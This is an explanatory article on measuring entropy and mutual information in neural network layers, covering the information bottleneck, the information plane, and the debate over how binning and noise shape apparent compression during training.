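# Measuring information inside neural networks: entropy, mutual information and what the numbers can show

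## Entropy, mutual information and the information plane

Information theory is the mathematical study of uncertainty and of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in the 1940s to analyse the compression and transmission of messages, and it is now also used in statistics, biology and machine learning. Researchers who study neural networks use it mainly to measure, in bits, how much information each layer's activity carries about the input that produced it and about the answer the network should give. A network may contain millions of internal values, most of them with no obvious meaning on their own, so describing each layer with two numbers would be a great simplification. Researchers have disputed since 2017 whether those numbers support the conclusions drawn from them.

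### Layers, training and the random variable T

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers, turns that list into another list, and so on until it reaches an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Each stage is a layer, each number in the list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector. A typical layer takes the previous vector t and computes

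t′ = σ(At + b)

where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets and σ is the activation function, a fixed curve that the layer applies to each neuron separately. Without σ the whole chain would collapse into a single linear map. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The choice looks like an engineering detail, but it turned out to matter a good deal to what researchers measured.

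The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small random batch of examples with known answers, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with another batch. One pass through the training data is an epoch. The aim is generalisation, or good performance on data outside the training set. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines the generalisation error as the expected gap between the average loss over the population of possible examples and the average loss over the training sample.

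Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Most current language models are transformers, which hold one vector for each token position. Each layer updates that vector using the vectors at other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and it corresponds to the activation vector in an image classifier.

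Entropy and mutual information are defined for random variables, but in most trained networks the same input always gives the same activations, so the randomness has to come from the choice of input. If we draw an input X at random from the data, the layer's activation vector T is also random. The label Y is the correct answer for that input. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) treated the whole layer as one random variable instead of studying its neurons one at a time. They believed that training can end in a huge number of different networks with nearly the same performance, and concluded that the interpretation of a single neuron is "practically meaningless". Much of the later interpretability research looks for single features that are meaningful, but the definitions below apply whichever view is right.

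### Entropy and mutual information

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so an event with probability one half carries one bit and an event with probability one quarter carries two. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, illustrate entropy with coloured marbles drawn from an urn. If four colours are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and the shortest binary record of the draws uses two digits per marble. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because a good code can use one digit for the most common colour and three for each of the two rarest. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, in which case it equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Some authors use natural logarithms,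 which give entropy in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows T:

H(X|T) = Σ p(t) Σ p(x|t) log₂(1/p(x|t))

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

The two forms are always equal, so T provides as much information about X as X does about T. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects any statistical dependence, not only a linear one. In a deterministic network, the input fixes the activations completely, so H(T|X) is zero and, by the second form, I(X;T) equals H(T). All of this assumes that T takes a countable number of values. Real activations vary continuously, which causes serious problems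 for the formula.

Suppose, for example, that there are four equally likely inputs, a, b, c and d, where a and b have label 0 and c and d have label 1. Then H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose also that a layer gives one activation for a and b, and a different one for c and d. Knowing the activation narrows the four inputs down to two, so H(X|T) is 1 bit and I(X;T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The activation also determines the label, so H(Y|T) is zero and I(T;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The layer has discarded one bit of information about the input that was irrelevant to the label.

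Other layers for the same four inputs give other pairs of values:

| What the layer does | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four inputs apart | 2 | 1 |
| Merges a with b, keeps c and d apart | 1.5 | 1 |
| Merges a with b, and c with d | 1 | 1 |
| Merges a with c, and b with d | 1 | 0 |
| Merges all four | 0 | 0 |

A layer that merges a with c and b with d is useless for the task, yet it has the same I(X;T) as the layer that merges inputs by label. I(X;T) doesn't show which information about the input a layer keeps, so analysts also report I(T;Y).

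### The data processing inequality

In an ordinary feed-forward network, each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone, so once the first layer's output T₁ is known, the original input adds nothing to a prediction of the second layer's output T₂. A sequence of variables with this property is a Markov chain. Every Markov chain satisfies the data processing inequality, which means that later processing cannot add information about the input or the label.

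H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

The proof is short. Ask how much T₁ and T₂ together reveal about X. One may count the contribution of T₁ first and then whatever T₂ adds, or start with T₂ and then count whatever T₁ adds. The total is the same:

I(X;T₁) + I(X;T₂|T₁) = I(X;T₂) + I(X;T₁|T₂)

The second term on the left is zero because T₂ adds no information about X once T₁ is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;T₁) is at least as large as I(X;T₂). In the four-input example, once a layer has merged a with b, no later layer can separate them.

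In a transformer, the theorem applies to the vectors at all positions in a layer taken together. A single position's hidden state can gain information about the text from one layer to the next, because it receives information from other positions.

The data processing inequality applies only to the true values of mutual information, and researchers work with estimates. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) reviews a network with a layer of two neurons followed by a layer of twelve. The estimated I(X;T) was higher for the later layer throughout training, which the inequality rules out for the true values. This happened because the researchers who measured it had sorted each layer's activations into intervals separately, and twelve neurons allow far more combinations of intervals than two.

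### Invariance, and its price

Mutual information has a second property that made it attractive for networks: it does not change under invertible relabelling. If ψ and φ are functions that one can undo, then

I(X;T) = I(ψ(X);φ(T))

In the example, the mutual information is the same whether the layer outputs 0 and 1 or 7 and −3. Shuffling the neurons, rescaling them, or rotating the whole space of activations doesn't change it either.

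Most ways of comparing layers lack a common unit. Distances between activation vectors, for example, depend on the scale of the activations and the number of neurons, so a distance of 5 in a layer of ten neurons has no clear relation to a distance of 5 in a layer of a thousand. Measuring information in bits seemed to offer a common unit. The data processing inequality added an order, since the values could only fall from one layer to the next. A researcher could therefore hope to compare a shallow network with a deep one, or an early layer with a late one, and ask which preserved what the task requires more efficiently.

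The drawback is that mutual information does not reflect how hard the information is to extract, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge. If the four inputs lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, one labelling can separate low from high and another odd from even. Both give I(X;Y) = 1 bit, although a single threshold is enough to read off the first label and the second needs several. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby propose noise as a remedy. If the label is less certain for inputs near the boundary between classes, the probabilities reflect where that boundary lies, and with it some of the geometry of the problem.

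### The information bottleneck

In the example, a good layer discarded the irrelevant bit and preserved the relevant one. The general form of this idea is older than deep learning. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) set out to define "relevant" information, which Shannon had deliberately left out of his theory. One of their examples was speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so anyone who cares only about the words can compress the recording enormously. Rate distortion theory, the classical theory of lossy compression, requires a function that scores how bad each error is, and nobody knows the correct function for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced that function with a second variable, Y. If the words matter, Y is the transcript, but if the question is who was speaking, Y is the speaker's identity and different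 features of the recording become relevant.

The information bottleneck is then an optimisation problem. Among all ways of turning X into a representation T, including random ones, find the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalises each bit the representation keeps about the input. The second rewards each bit it keeps about the label, and β sets the weight of that reward relative to the penalty. When β is zero, the best representation maps every input to a single point. As β grows without limit, the best representation becomes arbitrarily detailed.

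In the four-input example, the layer that merges inputs by label scores 1 − β, the layer that keeps them all apart scores 2 − β, and the layer that merges them all scores 0. Lower scores are better, so merging by label is better than keeping the inputs apart for every β, and better than merging them all when β exceeds 1. Statisticians would call the label-merging representation a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest summary of X that preserves all the information about Y. Exact summaries of this kind are rare outside special families of distributions, and the bottleneck lets the summary lose some information about Y, with β setting the penalty for the loss. Plotting the best achievable pairs of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every β gives a curve, and no representation can lie above it.

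Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed essentially the same mathematical problem in 1975, for an unrelated purpose.

### The 2015 proposal

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed characterising each layer of a deep network by the information it retains about the input and about the label, and comparing it with the best achievable curve. These two quantities define the information plane, usually drawn with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one. A network with ten hidden layers becomes ten points, and the rows of the table above are five points on such a plane. By the data processing inequality, neither quantity can increase from one layer to the next, so the points can move left or down but never right or up. In an efficient network, they would move far to the left and hardly down.

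Squared error and similar measures score only the output, whereas the information plane gives each hidden layer its own score. Tishby and Zaslavsky's criterion for a single layer adds the information the layer keeps about the previous layer to β times the label information lost between the two. Later layers cannot recover this lost information.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is "necessary for generalization". An estimate of I(T;Y) from only N training examples may exceed the true value, and a theorem they borrowed from earlier work limits the excess. The limit is proportional to k|Y|/√N, where k is the number of distinct states the representation can take and |Y| is the number of labels. They treated k as roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), so each bit removed from I(X;T) halves the limit.

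That inference goes beyond what the theorem proves. A loose limit allows a large error but does not show that one occurs, and a representation with many states might generalise well for reasons the limit does not account for.

Tishby and Zaslavsky reported no measurements in their 2015 paper. They drew a hypothetical path for a network across the plane and made no prediction about stages of training, although later writers sometimes credit them with one. They saw no reason to think that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took measurements from the layers of small networks throughout training and reported a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase.

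### Description, training and behaviour

An analyst may use entropy and mutual information to describe a representation, to understand training, or to explain what the network does. These aims require different evidence, and it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing.

The most modest use of these measures is description. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a simple decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, excluding layers that look at a single position, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. They do not present this as an estimate of mutual information, which is hard to obtain in deep layers and depends heavily on the method. They also ran the test on layers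 with random weights, which is a useful check because a narrow layer loses detail whether or not it has been trained. For language models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output. In these experiments, entropy described the layers fairly but was a poor guide to their quality, because semantic performance was weak in the most compressed layers and meanings separated cleanly only in later ones.

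In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo2 7B, an openly available language model, through its initial training on text. They report that information about the predicted output rose first and that the model then slowly compressed its input. A falling estimate is evidence of compression only if it falls because the representation lost information, and not because the activations changed scale or shape in a way that affects the estimator. The architecture of transformers also gives reason to expect less compression than in the small networks of 2017. Each transformer layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's result to the vector it received, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that such connections tend to inhibit compression.

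The most ambitious aim is to explain a network's behaviour, and part of the link between information and performance can be proved. If a classifier chooses among ten equally likely classes and is right 95% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that every layer must hold at least about 2.9 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 3.3. Geiger stresses that holding this information does not guarantee accuracy, because a layer may hold all the label information in a form the rest of the network cannot use.

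Apart from that theorem, the evidence is mostly correlational. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information the representations of 47 language models carry about which responses people prefer, and found that it correlates with benchmark performance at r = 0.76. A correlation of that size is useful for predicting which models will do well, but it doesn't establish whether the information causes the performance or better training produces both. And since mutual information is an average over all inputs, even a causal link would apply to a model's general performance and would not explain why it gave a particular answer.

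## Making the quantity finite: where the noise comes from

In a deterministic network, I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the layer's activations. When activations vary continuously, this entropy is infinite if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. If the analyst instead treats the dataset itself as the distribution, the entropy is a constant that depends only on the size of the dataset.

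### Continuous inputs: infinite information

Suppose X is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a neuron passes it on unchanged, so T = X. Learning which half of the range contains T gives 1 bit of information about X. Learning which quarter gives 2 bits, learning which of 1,024 equal intervals gives 10, and each further halving adds another bit, without limit. A tanh neuron squeezes the range, but the squeezing is reversible, so T still determines every digit of X.

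The formula leads to the same result. For continuous variables, the counterpart of entropy is differential entropy,

h(T) = ∫ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)) dt

and I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X). Differential entropy can be negative. A variable spread evenly over an interval of width ε has differential entropy log₂ ε, which falls without limit as ε shrinks. In a deterministic network, the input confines T to a single point, so h(T|X) is minus infinity and I(X;T) is plus infinity.

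This derivation assumes that T has a density, but T has none when, for example, a layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved a more general theorem in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. If part of the input distribution has a continuous density and the activations are tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero), then I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible weights.

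The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU because ReLU is flat for negative numbers. Amjad and Geiger give the example of two ReLU neurons that together compute a ramp, which is zero up to some point, rises over a short stretch and then stays flat. If every possible input lies on the flat parts, T takes only two values and I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. If a continuous part of the input distribution falls on the slope, I(X;T) is infinite.

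The vertical axis of the information plane, I(T;Y), does not have this problem, because it cannot exceed H(Y), which is finite for any finite set of classes. Digital images are discrete, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels has an entropy of up to 6,272 bits, and Geiger considers a continuous distribution the appropriate model for such a space.

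### A finite dataset: always log N

Many analysts avoid the infinity by treating the N samples as the whole population, each with probability 1/N, so H(X) = log₂ N. If the network gives every sample a different activation vector, T also takes N equally likely values, and H(T) = log₂ N whatever the weights are. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 4,096 equally likely inputs in their 2017 experiment. Since 4,096 = 2¹², the true I(X;T) is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, in every layer at every epoch.

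Distinct inputs keep distinct activations for a geometric reason. Two different inputs x and x′ produce the same value in a neuron with weights a only if a·(x − x′) = 0. The weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A plane has no volume, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of lying on it. Because tanh is strictly increasing, the two values remain different after it is applied, and the same argument applies at the next layer. The result holds for all of the roughly 8.4 million pairs among 4,096 inputs, because the probability that any of a finite number of zero-probability events occurs is also zero.

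This holds even for narrow layers because a deterministic network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few activations, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). I(T;Y) is also constant, at I(X;Y), which was about 0.99 bits in the 2017 task. Every layer of that network therefore sits at the same point in the true information plane throughout training.

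Computers round numbers too finely for the rounding to matter much. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so in principle one could treat an ordinary network as discrete and compute its information exactly. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, expected the result to be almost entirely uninformative. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, had already tried it on the 2017 task. In most layers the information stayed at 12 bits throughout. It fell only in the last, smallest layers of the tanh network, near the end of training, when the activations came so close to −1 and 1 that the computer could no longer represent the differences.

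A similar result holds for language models, whose inputs are discrete but whose hidden states are continuous. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. For standard smooth components, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, and finding one choice of weights that gives the prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. The result still holds after training because a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot concentrate the distribution of weights on a set of zero volume.

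Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested. They also found none when the weights were stored at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. So for N distinct prompts, I(X;T) is again log N. But in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of hidden states was only about 0.001 apart. A pair that close still counts as fully distinct, even though a little noise would make it impossible to tell the two prompts apart.

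When a plot shows I(X;T) rising and falling in a deterministic network, the changes depend on a loss of precision that the analyst introduced. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the fluctuations in earlier plots "must be due to estimation errors rather than changes in mutual information". The plots may still measure something real about the activations, but what they measure depends on how the analyst discarded precision.

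### Where the loss of precision enters

Researchers have introduced the loss at several points. In the table, f(X) is the activation vector of an ordinary network.

| Method | What takes the place of f(X) | Does the network itself lose the precision? |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | The interval in which each activation falls | No |
| Noise assumed for the analysis | f(X) plus random noise | No |
| Gaussian noise in the network | Noisy activations, which the next layer receives | Yes |
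| Continuous dropout | Activations multiplied by random factors | Yes, in training |
| Discrete activations | Rounded activations, which the next layer receives | Yes |

Binning and assumed noise are closer than they look. With binning, a whole range of inputs lands in one interval, which has much the same effect as blurring the activations. With assumed noise, the analyst takes the activations of an ordinary network and computes

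I(X;T) = h(f(X) + Z) − h(Z)

where Z is usually Gaussian and independent of the input. The result is finite because the noise has some width. On a finite dataset, each activation vector becomes the centre of a Gaussian cloud. If the clouds lie far apart, the information is log N, and if they all coincide, it is zero. Geiger notes that the width of the noise therefore plays the same role as the width of a bin.

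### Equal functions, unequal information

Saxe and colleagues object that the noise makes the measure depend on details that have no effect on what the network computes. The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden neuron, which multiplies the input by w, and an output neuron, which multiplies the result by 1/w. The output is X for every w other than zero. Suppose that X is Gaussian with variance 1 and that the analyst assumes noise Z of variance 1. The noisy hidden activation T = wX + Z is Gaussian with variance w² + 1. Since a Gaussian variable with variance v has differential entropy ½ log₂(2πev),

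I(X;T) = ½ log₂(2πe(1 + w²)) − ½ log₂(2πe) = ½ log₂(1 + w²)

This gives 0.007 bits at w = 0.1, 0.5 bits at w = 1, 3.33 bits at w = 10 and 6.64 bits at w = 100. All four networks produce the same outputs, so they generalise equally well. If training reduced w from 10 to 1 while the output weight grew to match, the plot would show 2.8 bits of compression even though the network's outputs had not changed.

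Adding noise to the calculation removes two properties that made mutual information attractive. It is no longer invariant under invertible relabelling, since multiplying the activations by ten is invertible but changes the result. The data processing inequality also fails, because each layer receives the clean activation of the layer before it, while the analyst's calculation uses a noisy one. A layer that multiplies the previous layer by ten would therefore seem to gain information about the input. For these reasons, Saxe and colleagues argue that mutual information no longer provides a common scale for comparing architectures.

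A partial remedy is to scale the noise with the activations. Amjad and Geiger recommend this, for bins as well as noise, when the measure serves as a training objective, because a network could otherwise lower its loss merely by rescaling. If the noise in the example has standard deviation w, the information is 0.5 bits for every w. But this removes only the effect of scale, and an invertible function that squeezes some activations together and spreads others out still changes the measured information.

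### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues imposed three requirements on the noise. It had to be part of the network's own operation, so that the measure would describe the representations the network had learned. It had to act equally in all directions, as equal-width bins do, so that the results would bear on the earlier binned plots. Most important, in their view, it had to keep the network close to those people train in practice.

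Their network adds fresh Gaussian noise to every neuron in every hidden layer, in training as well as in measurement:

Tₗ = fₗ(Tₗ₋₁) + Zₗ

Here l is the layer number, and each component of Zₗ has standard deviation s, the noise level. The output layer has no noise. Each layer receives the noisy vector from the layer before, so the layers form a Markov chain and the data processing inequality holds again. In the rescaling example, if the hidden noise reaches the output, the output is (wX + Z)/w = X + Z/w, so a network with w = 10 produces a cleaner output than one with w = 1. The gap of 2.8 bits now corresponds to a real difference between the networks' outputs.

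The noise level s also limits how much information a layer can hold. A tanh activation lies between −1 and 1, so by Shannon's formula for a Gaussian channel, each neuron can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) bits. At s = 0.1 this is 3.33 bits, so a layer of three tanh neurons can hold about 10 bits, which is too few to distinguish all 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task. At s = 0.005, which Goldfeld and colleagues used for that task, the limit for three neurons is about 23 bits.

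To test the third requirement, they trained four-layer image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted their errors on 10,000 validation images. Each figure is the mean over eight random starting points, given with its standard deviation.

| Noise level s | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 50 ± 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
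| 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

Up to a level of 0.1, the noise barely reduced accuracy, and the noisy networks learned representations similar to those of the noiseless one. At 0.5, a quarter of the range of tanh, the noisy networks misclassified more than a fifth of the digits. This is good evidence that mild noise is harmless in a small tanh classifier, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of much larger networks.

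Researchers choose the noise level, and their choice can change the shape of the I(X;T) curve. Goldfeld and colleagues showed this in a network with a single tanh neuron and four inputs. With little noise, I(X;T) rose and then fell in two steps. With more noise, which blurred three of the inputs together from the start, it only rose. They would ideally use the noise level that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but they sometimes raised it so that an accurate estimate needed fewer samples, which also changed the quantity they were estimating.

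Lorenzen and colleagues object that noisy networks are fundamentally different from deterministic ones, so findings about them do not carry over directly. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025), a study of networks trained to respond to a hidden trigger, nevertheless uses noisy networks, on the grounds that noise or rounding applied from outside is not an intrinsic part of the network.

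### Dropout and discrete activations

Many networks already contain randomness during training in the form of dropout, which usually switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that this randomness does not make I(X;T) finite when the input is continuous. With some positive probability, dropout leaves every neuron on, and the activations then carry infinite information about the input. Even if one excludes that case, dropout has only finitely many on-off patterns, so the information is still infinite unless those patterns almost always block the signal completely, in which case it is zero. When the information is infinite, any finite estimate of it is off by an infinite amount.

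Continuous dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor, such as a Gaussian with mean 1. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer showed that this makes the information finite for ReLU networks with bounded inputs and a bounded input density. The noise shrinks with the activation and vanishes at zero, so the proof has to show that activations are not extremely close to zero too often. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

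Multiplicative noise also avoids the problem in the rescaling example. If T = wXD, where D is the random factor, then w scales the signal and the noise equally, so I(X;T) does not depend on w. But continuous dropout is less common than on-off dropout, and engineers normally turn dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again.

The strength of the noise affects the measured information, whatever kind of noise is used. In a simulation, Adilova and colleagues could make the information low either by moving the representations of each class closer together or by adding more noise, so a low value alone is not enough to determine which of the two caused it.

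Networks with discrete activations need no added noise. Lorenzen and colleagues rounded each activation to one of 256 values during training and passed the rounded value to the next layer. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, used neurons that output only 0 or 1. In both cases, a layer's entropy is finite and describes values that the network itself uses. This entropy can still be uninformative, because two neurons with 256 values each have 65,536 joint states, more than enough to give each of 4,096 inputs its own state.

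### The argument for noise in the 2017 paper

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby regard noise as essential, because without it mutual information does not distinguish a simple rule from a complex one. They therefore replaced the hard rule in their task with a soft one,

p(y = 1|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(g(x) − θ)))

where g(x) is a score for the input, θ is the threshold between the labels and γ sets how sharply the probability switches. On this view, sensitivity to geometry is the purpose of the noise, and it is no objection that a noisy measure changes when the geometry does.

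Saxe and colleagues grant that a measure with assumed noise can describe the complexity of a representation. But the 2017 networks had no noise or bins in training or testing, so it remains unclear whether resistance to such noise is related to how well a network generalises. The argument from complexity also concerns only the labels. Softening them makes I(X;Y) depend on the shape of the rule, but T is still a deterministic function of X, and I(X;T) is still 12 bits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's activations into 30 intervals, and this binning produced all the movement along the horizontal axis of the 2017 plots.

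## Binning activations, and how the bins shape the result

Binning is popular because sorting activations into intervals and counting them takes little computation. But the analyst chooses the width and position of the intervals, and the same trained network can appear to compress under one choice and not under another. Much of the dispute that followed the 2017 experiment is about this effect.

### The procedure

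To place one layer at one moment of training on the information plane, an analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Run N inputs through the network and record the layer's d activations for each input.
2. Cut each neuron's range into m intervals, called bins, and replace each activation with the number of its bin.
3. Treat the list of d bin numbers as a single symbol. Two inputs share a symbol only if all d numbers match.
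4. Count n(t), the inputs that produce symbol t; n(y), the inputs with label y; and n(t,y), the inputs with both.
5. Compute the two coordinates from the counts, writing T̂ for the binned version of T:

I(X;T̂) = H(T̂) = Σ (n(t)/N) log₂(N/n(t))

I(T̂;Y) = Σ (n(t,y)/N) log₂(N·n(t,y)/(n(t)·n(y)))

The first line contains only an entropy because the input fully determines the symbol. Repeating the steps for every layer at many epochs gives the paths across the plane.

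Suppose a layer has two tanh neurons with four bins each, and there are eight inputs, four with each label. Four inputs produce the symbol (1,4), and three of those have label 0. Two inputs produce (4,2), both with label 1. The last two produce (4,3), one with each label. Then I(X;T̂) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. Knowing the symbol reduces the entropy of the labels from 1 bit to an average of 0.66 bits, so I(T̂;Y) is 0.34 bits.

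Binning discards the distance between activations. With four equal bins between −1 and 1, activations of 0.49 and 0.51 fall in different bins, just as −0.9 and 0.9 do, while 0.51 and 0.99 fall in the same bin and count as identical.

A layer of d neurons with m bins each has mᵈ possible symbols, so its binned entropy cannot exceed d log₂ m. With 30 bins, this limit is 9.8 bits for two neurons and 14.7 bits for three. Three neurons could therefore give each of 4,096 inputs its own symbol, which requires only 12 bits. In wide layers almost every input does get its own symbol, so the estimate stays close to log₂ N, where N is the number of inputs.

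### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task with few enough inputs to enumerate. Each input was 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 patterns. The label depended on whether a score that stays the same when the sphere rotates passed a threshold, set so that the two labels were about equally common. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and a layer that kept only a pattern's group would lose no information about the label. Since 64 groups have an entropy of at most 6 bits, at least half of the 12 bits in the input were irrelevant to the task.

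The networks had up to seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. All layers used tanh except the last, which used a sigmoid, a similar curve running from 0 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent with no explicit penalty on complexity. They repeated the training from 50 random initialisations, each with a new random selection of training patterns, usually 85% of the total. To bin the activations, they divided tanh's output range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins.

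They computed both coordinates over all 4,096 patterns, including those left out of training. Because they had written the rule themselves, they could use its exact label probabilities, which most analysts have to estimate by counting labels. The vertical axis therefore measured how well a layer captured the true rule, and a network could not score higher on it merely by memorising its training sample.

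At the start of training, the random weights destroyed much of the label information before it reached the deeper layers. I(T̂;Y) rose over the first few hundred epochs (the fitting phase), and then I(X;T̂) fell slowly over thousands of epochs (the compression phase). The layers nearest the output compressed first. In a comparison of networks of different depths, a first hidden layer of 12 neurons stayed in the top right corner of the plane, having lost no measurable information about the input or the label.

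The 50 networks followed similar paths and finished at nearby points, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged the paths. The two phases also appeared when they trained the networks on only 5% or 45% of the patterns, and in a second task that lacked the symmetry of the first.

They expected the fitting phase, since the network was trained to make correct predictions. But the training objective did not require it to discard information about the input, and they called their observation and explanation of the compression phase their main result. They attributed compression to the randomness of the training steps, and argued that it brings layers close to the optimal bottleneck curve and helps networks generalise. They thought it was probably a general property of this kind of training, but wrote that it "should be verified on larger problems".

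### ReLU, and a model with one neuron

Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and obtained the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. ReLU has no upper limit, so they had to choose a range for the bins. They trained the network first, found the largest activation any unit reached at any epoch, and placed 100 equal bins between the minimum and that maximum. I(X;T̂) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase, although the network generalised well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on handwritten digits, and with two estimators that do not use bins.

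They explained the difference with a model small enough to solve exactly. A single neuron receives a Gaussian input X with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh. The analyst then sorts the result into four equal bins, with interior edges at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Since tanh(0.549) = 0.5, the activation falls in the top bin when X is above 0.549/w and in the bottom bin when X is below −0.549/w. The table gives the resulting probabilities and information. For comparison, the last column is for ReLU applied to the same wX, with bins 0.5 wide starting at zero.

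| Weight w | Probability of each outer tanh bin | Probability of each inner tanh bin | tanh, bits | ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.209 | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.478 | 0.022 | 1.26 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.002 | 1.04 | 5.33 |

At w = 0.1, every activation is close to zero, so the bins show only the sign of the input. At w = 1, the activations spread almost evenly over the four bins. At w = 10, most of them are close to −1 or 1, where tanh is nearly flat, and the bins again show little more than the sign. The true I(X;T) is infinite in every row.

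A tanh neuron whose weight grows during training moves down the table, so its measured information first rises and then falls. Saxe and colleagues argue that the weights have to grow for most tasks of interest, because tanh is almost linear near zero and a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input. In their networks, the weights did grow, and histograms showed the activations moving into the flat regions of tanh. The second phase may be slow because changing a weight barely changes the output where tanh is flat, which weakens the error signal that drives training.

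Nothnagel and Geiger offer a related explanation for the early rise in I(X;T̂) that binned plots often show during fitting. Small initial weights produce small activations that occupy only a few bins, so the measured information starts low. Small weights do not have this effect on a binary neuron, which outputs 1 for any positive value and 0 otherwise. In the binary networks whose paths they plotted, the measured information was highest at the first epoch.

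With ReLU, negative inputs all give zero and land in the lowest bin, whatever the weight. The positive half spreads over more bins as the weight grows, because ReLU has no upper flat region that would put large activations in the same bin. Once w is large, each further tenfold increase adds about 1.7 bits, which is half of log₂ 10, because only half of the inputs are affected.

Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that the model, which has one neuron and one input, cannot show two ways in which a real layer might compress. Several neurons could come to respond almost identically, or the layer could stop responding to irrelevant parts of the input. The model shows that growing weights alone can make a binned estimate rise and then fall, not that they are the only cause.

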